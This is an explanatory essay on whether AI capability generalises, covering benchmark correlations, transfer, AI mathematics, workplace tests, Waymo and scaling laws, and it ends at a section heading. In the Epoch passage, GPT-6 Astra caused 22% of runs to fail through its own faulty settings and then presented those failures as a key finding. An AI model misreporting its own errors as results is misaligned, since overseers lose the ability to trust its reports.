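Learning a game with fixed rules and a definite way to win may or may not be a step towards the less orderly work that most people do. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called assuming that it is a "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades accusing AI researchers of it. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, argued that limited early success is no basis for predicting that a project will eventually succeed. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared AI optimism to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

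The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell repeated this criticism in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Admirers had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards more general AI. Mitchell thought these admirers were wrong to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, and like Dreyfus she named common sense as the obstacle.

Two of her examples turned out very differently. Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside games like chess, while GPT-3's successors write software and learn unfamiliar games. So the first-step argument is bad, but its conclusion is sometimes true. To judge a particular case, we need to know whether skill at one kind of task brings skill at others, and whether those skills are reliable.

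### Scores that rise together

If a model's skills were unrelated, its score on one test would be a poor guide to its score on another. Researchers check this by fitting a formula such as

sᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is the score of model i on test j, aⱼ is how easy the test is, and gᵢ is a single number for the model's overall ability. The weight bⱼ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and eᵢⱼ is whatever remains unexplained.

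A single factor accounts for most of the variation in language models' test scores. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, David Ilić (2023) found that it accounted for 85% of the variation across two leaderboards, one with 1,232 models and one with 88. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) put the share at nearly 80% for one factor and about 97% for three. With eight tests, one factor would account for 80% if every pair of tests had a correlation of about 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.

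These figures are less impressive than they look. The models ranged from very small to large, and a large model trained on more text does better than a small one at nearly everything. Most of the tests also consisted of short questions with definite answers.

The leading models differ much less in overall ability, and their ranking depends on the test. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the programming test FrontierSWE v2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Gemini came first with 53.9% and Astra last with 41.4%.

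A correlation between scores also can't show that one skill produced another. A laboratory that separately improves its model's coding, spreadsheet work and legal drafting will see all three scores rise, even if none of the work helped the others. Testing whether one skill improves another requires an experiment that trains a model on a narrow set of tasks and measures its other skills.

### What practice on mathematics and code does for other work

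Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone comes close to testing whether narrow gains produce general ability. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 freely available reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Most of the models that had improved at mathematics improved little elsewhere.

Huan and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using two different methods. Reinforcement learning also improved its performance on other tasks, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made that performance worse.

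Transfer also depends on the subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems from six areas. The models got better at mathematics, code and science even when trained on other areas, but they improved much at logic puzzles, simulation and tables only when trained on that same area. Cheng and colleagues think this is because pretraining data contains plenty of mathematics, code and science but much less of the rest. If so, reinforcement learning partly brings out abilities that models already gained in pretraining, and transfer will be weak where they gained little.

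Both experiments used models far smaller than the current leading models, in which transfer may be stronger. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic reports improvement even on robot tasks for which it never explicitly trained the model. That looks like transfer, but comparing two versions of a product can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of new data or better vision.

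The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods behind the recent mathematical results to work for "anything you can definitely test". On this view, progress should be fastest where results are easy to check with certainty, and mathematics is the obvious example.

### Open problems in mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to settle for more than 150 years. The proof-checking language Lean confirmed the argument. By Alpöge's account, he steered the work towards a promising analogy, and Claude went far beyond him near the end.

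The result is one of many. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in a single year was four. Finding a counterexample can be easier than proving a general statement, but among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

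In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. It lists 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each solution cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. OpenAI had to withdraw three proofs and repair fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

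The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly 9%. For mathematics that is an extraordinary rate, because a failed attempt costs little and a proof checker can throw it away. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A solver that succeeds on 9% of attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. Real attempts at the same problem aren't independent, since a model may lack the same idea every time, but a good checker can still turn an unreliable solver into a reliable source of results. But an accountant who got 9% of tax returns right would be useless, even if some of the returns were brilliant.

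Even the proof checker Lean checks only that a proof proves the statement it receives, not that the statement matches the intended problem. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers point their AI agents at open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some were valid proofs of problems that someone had translated wrongly into Lean. In most jobs, making sure the question is the intended one is a large part of the work.

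### Work without an answer key

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project or drafting a short article (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather the context and use the tools themselves. Epoch graded the results by a list of criteria it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be content to automate the task.

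Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

Some of the errors were basic. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to copy, but produced a chart cluttered with too much information. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

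Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did meet the contractor standard for analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

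The test behind the headline result is a little harsher than it sounds, because Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right the first time, and now partly automates that step. A test that removes tasks once models can do them will always consist of tasks they can't do. The gap between the score and 100% also doesn't measure how far models fall short of people, because an employee's first draft may fall short too. The errors still matter, since a competent researcher would be expected to notice that a fifth of the runs had returned nothing.

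AI models still fail most paid freelance projects, but their success rate is rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests whether a model can complete whole projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that these projects have clear instructions and are fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean a model could do the whole job.

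Very strict scoring can make models look worse than they are. AA-Briefcase, a test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks in four projects that span several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and data files to search. The best model in June, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. But missing a few criteria is enough to fail a task under this scoring. For example, a model that meets each of 20 independent criteria 90% of the time would meet all of them only 12% of the time. More worryingly, no model met even half the criteria on 31 tasks.

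These weaknesses have more to do with judgement than with knowledge. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and considers its remaining gaps harder to pin down than the simple errors of earlier models. When he asked it to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra excellent at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted.

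### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Gaps in a model's knowledge do less harm if it declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at 59%. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. A model can therefore be highly capable without guessing often.

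A high rate doesn't by itself mean many errors, because it excludes the questions a model gets right. Suppose one model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, giving about 18 wrong answers. Another answers only 55 correctly but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, giving about 2. The second model's user has far less to check, even though that model is less knowledgeable.

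### How errors accumulate, and how checking helps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 independent steps only 37% of the time, according to the Tower of Hanoi formula, P = p^T. This holds only if the agent never fixes a mistake, but people who do long jobs notice most of their mistakes and go back to fix them.

Suppose an agent notices a share c of its errors at once, undoes them and tries the step again with the same chance of success. It gets past a step correctly with probability p, or fails, notices and starts again, with probability (1 − p)c. Adding up all the possible retries, its chance of eventually getting the step right is

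p′ = p / (1 − c(1 − p))

With p = 99%, the effect over a long task is very large.

| Share of errors noticed and fixed | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors can work about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Programming suits this kind of recovery because tests expose many mistakes and earlier versions of the code are easy to restore. In an Anthropic experiment, Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days as they wrote, tested and reviewed an operating system, which then started up on a laptop. A project that long would have had almost no chance of succeeding if the agents couldn't recover from errors.

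The calculation doesn't hold if the agent can't undo a mistake, such as a payment to the wrong person, or if it checks its work with the same misunderstanding that caused the error. When Astra mistook its own faulty settings for a discovery, rechecking the results under the same assumption would only have confirmed the mistake. A model that rates its own output above better work has a similar problem when it reviews.

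### Whether agents succeed every time

A model that solves a task once may fail it the next time, so testers run each task several times and count the share that the model solves on every run. On ShellBench, a test of everyday jobs involving emails, calendars and bills, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but succeeded on all three runs for fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. About a tenth of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result still broke a safety requirement.

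Results on other tests are similar. The data company Toloka found in mid-2026 that Claude Fable 5 solved 57.8% of business tasks on all five runs, compared with 50.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 (*Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*). In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test with real spreadsheets and reports (cited in International Business Times UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

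A model could answer 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in two very different ways. If every question were equally hard and each attempt independent, the model would need to be right about 91% of the time, since 0.91^5 is roughly 62.5%, and it would probably fail occasionally on any question. Or it might always answer the same 62.5% of questions correctly and always fail on the others. That would be much easier for users to manage, because they could learn which questions not to give it. Real results probably fall in between.

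Which model performs better can also depend on the harness. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost in Claude Code.

### Waymo's driverless taxis

Driverless cars can be compared with a large record of how people do the same job, which most tests of office work lack. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in many American cities. By the company's count, they have 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers, and 95% fewer serious ones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). The injury figure covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo covered 56 million miles and found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians (The San Francisco Standard, *Waymo will now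 drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José*, 2025).

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". The company had staged rare events, such as cars flipping over, on private tracks and trained its software on thousands of synthetic scenarios.

Waymo's cars still had trouble with road works. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

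On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, but it continued city rides and kept testing with a specialist behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company says the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

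The crash record and the ban are compatible, because a crash rate is an average over all the miles driven, and closed lanes account for very few of them. Most of Waymo's miles were on city streets, so the average is also weak evidence about freeways. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco as saying that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often fail to understand context.

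People drive into closed lanes too, and without knowing how often, we can't calculate an excess drop. But the failure came back in November, after corrective measures and an earlier restriction, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Similarly, training KataGo against known ring attacks didn't protect it from slightly different ones. Waymo's cars also share software, so a flaw can affect the whole fleet at once, whereas a person who misreads a road sign affects one car.

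### More code, but few more releases

Even when AI does a task well, the next stage of the work may limit the gain. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of code changes by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

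The output of finished software rose much less than coding activity. MIT Sloan reports that the 180% increase in coding activity brought only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. With interactive agents, lines of code rose 741% but releases rose only 20%, according to IT Brew. Developers also put moderately more new apps on the four major marketplaces the study examined, but total usage did not increase.

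Demirer and colleagues explain this by a weak link. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra AI work is a poor replacement for human work. A standard formula for this in economics is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, A is the work done with AI, H is human effort, and ρ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. The equal weights are only for illustration. If A and H both start at 1 and A rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by just 24%. If A grows without limit, output still rises by no more than 26%, because H has not changed.

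That ceiling rises if AI also takes over some of the human work. A model that could review code as dependably as it writes code would raise H as well as A, and the formula would then allow much larger gains. Epoch's results suggest that one of current models' weakest skills is judging work, including their own.

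## What a tenfold increase in compute buys

When a network performs poorly, the usual remedy is to train a larger one on more data. A scaling law estimates how much this will help. It is a formula that relates loss to the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, and researchers fit it to the results of many training runs. The two sides of the argument about progress often cite the same scaling law.

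### Early power laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They used larger and larger samples of the same data, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best network size for each sample. In all four fields, the error on new examples followed a power law in the number of training examples, m:

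ε(m) = α × m^(−β)

The exponent β determines how quickly the error falls as data grows. Halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. Theory had suggested a β of 0.5 or 1, which would require at most four times as much. The measured values were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. For translation, β was 0.128, so halving the error would take about 225 times as much data. Better network designs lowered α but left β unchanged. A better design therefore reduced error as much as a fixed multiple of the data would, but each further halving still took the same multiple of data as before.

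Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers that predict text. They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the amount of text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the networks' shape and the length of the passages. Loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. When only one factor held a model back, they found

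L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The last formula assumes that the developer divides compute optimally between parameters and text. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) argues that the work was influential more because of this range than because of the size of the exponents. The range allowed developers to predict the loss of a model trained with a great deal of compute from models trained with much less.

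Because the exponent for compute is small, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, to 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, of its previous value. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. At a loss of 2.00, a model's average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among e^2.00, or 7.4, equally likely tokens. An 11% cut, to 1.78, reduces that number to 5.9.

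Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text the models had not trained on. This mild distribution shift raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, so as the models improved, their loss on the new text fell in step with their loss on familiar text.

### More text for smaller models

By these formulas, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that size and text should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

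Much of the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule, which makes the steps of gradient descent smaller towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for runs of every length, so they measured the shorter runs before the steps had shrunk. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted their estimate of how the best model size grows with compute. Most of their models were also much smaller.

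Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with a formula that has three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the extra loss from using a finite network and finite text. Training takes about 6ND operations, because each parameter needs two operations per token to make the prediction and about four more to correct it.

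"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

But the fitted constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the coloured dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

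| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Best ratio of tokens to parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 | about 20 |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made it stop too early. One of the lead researchers later confirmed this. Rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse. The stated uncertainty was also implausibly small, since estimates that precise would have required about 600,000 training runs.

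The correction strengthened the main recommendation. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, as their other two methods suggested, and only the faulty fit implied 70. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that some of the published model sizes differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes calculated from the networks' designs, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays near 20 with either set of sizes.

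### A floor under the loss

The corrected formula gives very different estimates of how much additional compute helps. The table applies it to Gopher, Chinchilla, and a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute, with the increase divided equally between model size and training text.

| Model | Floor (E) | Cost of finite size | Cost of finite text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
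| Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 1.817 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |

Ten times the compute lowers the total loss by less than 3%, not 11%. But it lowers the part above the floor, which is the only part that training can remove, by a third. No amount of compute would halve the total loss. Halving the part above the floor would take about 50 times the compute, far less than the factor of a million suggests.

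*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the floor, E, makes the exponents look far too small. It also found that the Hoffmann formula fits the data worse than standard machine-learning methods do, and argued that the formula has no theoretical basis. The value of E is uncertain because it comes from extrapolating that formula.

Other recent measurements suggest that the simple power law flattens, as it would if the loss were approaching a floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) cites exponents of 0.050 and 0.048 from earlier work, but its own fits give about 0.03 at the large end, with hardly any difference between training methods. At 0.03, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 7%.

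### Diminishing returns and steady yearly gains

If compute multiplies by a factor g every year, the power law becomes

L(t) = L₀ × (g^(−0.05))^t

so the loss falls by the same percentage each year. The table assumes, for simplicity, a starting loss of 3 and a tenfold increase in compute every year.

| Year | Compute | Loss | Extra compute for each 0.1 off the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | – |
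| 1 | 10 | 2.67 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 2.38 | 31 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.12 | 350 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1.89 | 3,900 |

Critics can point to the last column, where the compute needed for the same improvement rises more than tenfold every year, and optimists can point to the third, where the loss keeps falling by 11% a year. Both are right about the formula. They disagree about whether compute can keep growing exponentially, which doesn't depend on the formula. If the loss has a floor, only the part above the floor keeps falling by a roughly constant percentage each year.

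Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that nobody has shown intelligence comes in equal steps. Taking logarithms of the power law gives −ln L = 0.05 × ln C + constant, so Altman's statement follows if "intelligence" means −ln L. That is a choice of scale, and on other scales the same models' progress would appear to speed up or slow down.

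Real laboratories don't increase their compute by the same factor for every model, so their losses fall less regularly. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, gives the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 on a held-out sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI doing the research.

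Some of the contrast may come from the measurement. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed how it divided text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer and therefore harder to predict, the loss would have appeared to fall more slowly around that time than it really did. The change in tokens alone wouldn't explain the steep fall two years later. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, though he notes that the held-out sample is small.

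### The $100 billion forecast for ImageNet

The best-known warning about the price of progress is Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues' *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They collected 1,058 papers and compared the accuracy of published models with the compute behind them. For ImageNet, they found that compute had grown as roughly the ninth power of performance:

C ∝ (1 / error rate)^9

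Halving the error rate would take 2⁹, or 512, times the compute. The exponent, estimated at 9, had a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13.9, and compute explained 43% of the variation between models.

Thompson and colleagues argued that even in theory, training compute should grow with at least the fourth power of the reduction in error. Statistical error shrinks at best as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. Deep networks work best with more parameters than examples, so the network must also grow fourfold. Training compute depends on the number of parameters times the number of examples, so it rises 16-fold, or 2⁴.

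At the time, the best error rate on ImageNet was 11.5%, at a training cost of around $1 million. Thompson and colleagues forecast that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute and cost about $100 billion, and that reaching 1% would cost $10²⁰. These forecasts match a power of about 14, which they obtained by measuring compute as the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time. The ninth power would give (11.5/5)⁹, or about 1,800 times the compute, and a cost of less than $2 billion. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as a power law but implied that reaching 5% would cost $10¹⁹. So the forecast that costs would rise was much better supported than the specific amounts.

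They didn't expect anyone to pay such sums. They argued, and repeated in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2021, that progress would stall without much more efficient methods. Their data suggested that three years of improvements in methods were worth a tenfold increase in compute.

The 5% target may still be out of reach. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison had an error rate of 9.0%, part of which may come from the single-label scoring rule. ImageNet also became less important as researchers turned to models such as CLIP. Thompson and colleagues were right that improving accuracy on a fixed test through compute alone gets extremely expensive. Their broader warning, that compute would soon hold back a range of applications, has proved less accurate because laboratories spent far more than before and also found better methods.

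### Common skills first, rare ones later

There are several theories of why loss follows a power law. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a fairly simple one in 2023. Suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills and facts, some of which come up constantly and most of which come up rarely. If the k-th most common one comes up with a frequency proportional to

1 / k^(1+a)

and a network has room for n of them, it does best to learn the n most common. The loss that remains comes from all the rest, and adding up their frequencies gives approximately

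1/(n+1)^(1+a) + 1/(n+2)^(1+a) + … ≈ 1 / (a × n^a)

This is a power law in n. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters and a is 0.35, doubling the size of the network removes about 22% of the loss that comes from its limited size. With each doubling, the network learns as many new skills as it already had, but the new ones are rarer, so they help less.

The theory partly explains one power law by assuming another, though frequencies in language often follow one. It also suggests why scaling might reduce brittleness without ending it. A larger network covers more rare cases, but there are always rarer ones, and its remaining errors are concentrated in those.

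### How a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability

According to the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.03 lower than Gopher's, yet its exam score is more than seven points higher. One reason is that loss is an average over all text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand requires long division. If a model's probability of getting those tokens right rises from 10% to 90%, its average loss falls by only ln(9)/1,000, or about 0.002.

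Test scores can also jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance while larger ones did well, and called these abilities emergent. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that most such jumps came from the way the tasks were scored. If an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only when all ten are right, the score is p¹⁰, where p is the chance of getting each token right, as in the Tower of Hanoi formula.

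| Chance of getting each token right | Score on ten-token answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

As the model's accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70%, its score stays close to zero because the test gives credit only for fully correct answers. A test that gave credit for each correct token would show steady progress.

This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. An account number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless, so the user does experience a sudden change. The explanation also doesn't help a developer choose which tasks to measure. Developers may be able to predict a model's loss years ahead, but they can't predict what a model with that loss will be able to do. OpenAI says its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once they reached a loss of about 0.76, compared with 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and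 that nobody could have known beforehand that this would happen at that point.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He compares the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The figures below come from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

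| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost equal loss, but their index scores span 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below the two reasoning models, o1 and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Judging by pretraining loss alone would have missed most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models.

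### Running short of text

At 20 tokens per parameter, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, though the total could be as little as a third of that or more than three times as much. At the same ratio, a single run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations would use all 300 trillion.

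Developers of small models use text much faster than that. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but that ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is roughly proportional to its size. With the same training compute, a ratio of 20 would have produced a model of about 77 billion parameters. By the corrected formula, the smaller model's loss is about 0.05 higher, roughly the difference a tenfold increase in compute would make, but the model needs just over a tenth of the compute to run. The formula is based on different text, so this comparison is only rough.

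Training on the same text more than once can stretch the supply. The original formula can't show how well this works because the runs behind it used each token only once, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, but that further passes help less and less.

Another way is to have a model paraphrase existing text or write new text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the Hoffmann formula to cover all of these methods:

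L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η × D′)^β

D′ is the number of repeated, paraphrased or invented tokens, and η, between 0 and 1, is how much each is worth compared with a fresh one. Suppose a laboratory has 1 trillion fresh tokens and adds 3 trillion paraphrased ones with η = 0.5. Its effective supply is 2.5 trillion tokens, and with the corrected constants the loss due to finite text falls from 0.085 to 0.061. Three trillion more fresh tokens would have lowered it to 0.051, so in this example the paraphrases provide about 70% of the benefit. But η depends on the size of the model and on how much derived text there is for each fresh token, so the laboratory can't keep adding paraphrases and expect the same return.

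The shortage therefore makes further gains from pretraining more expensive, but it doesn't determine when they will stop. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026 despite the shortage.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

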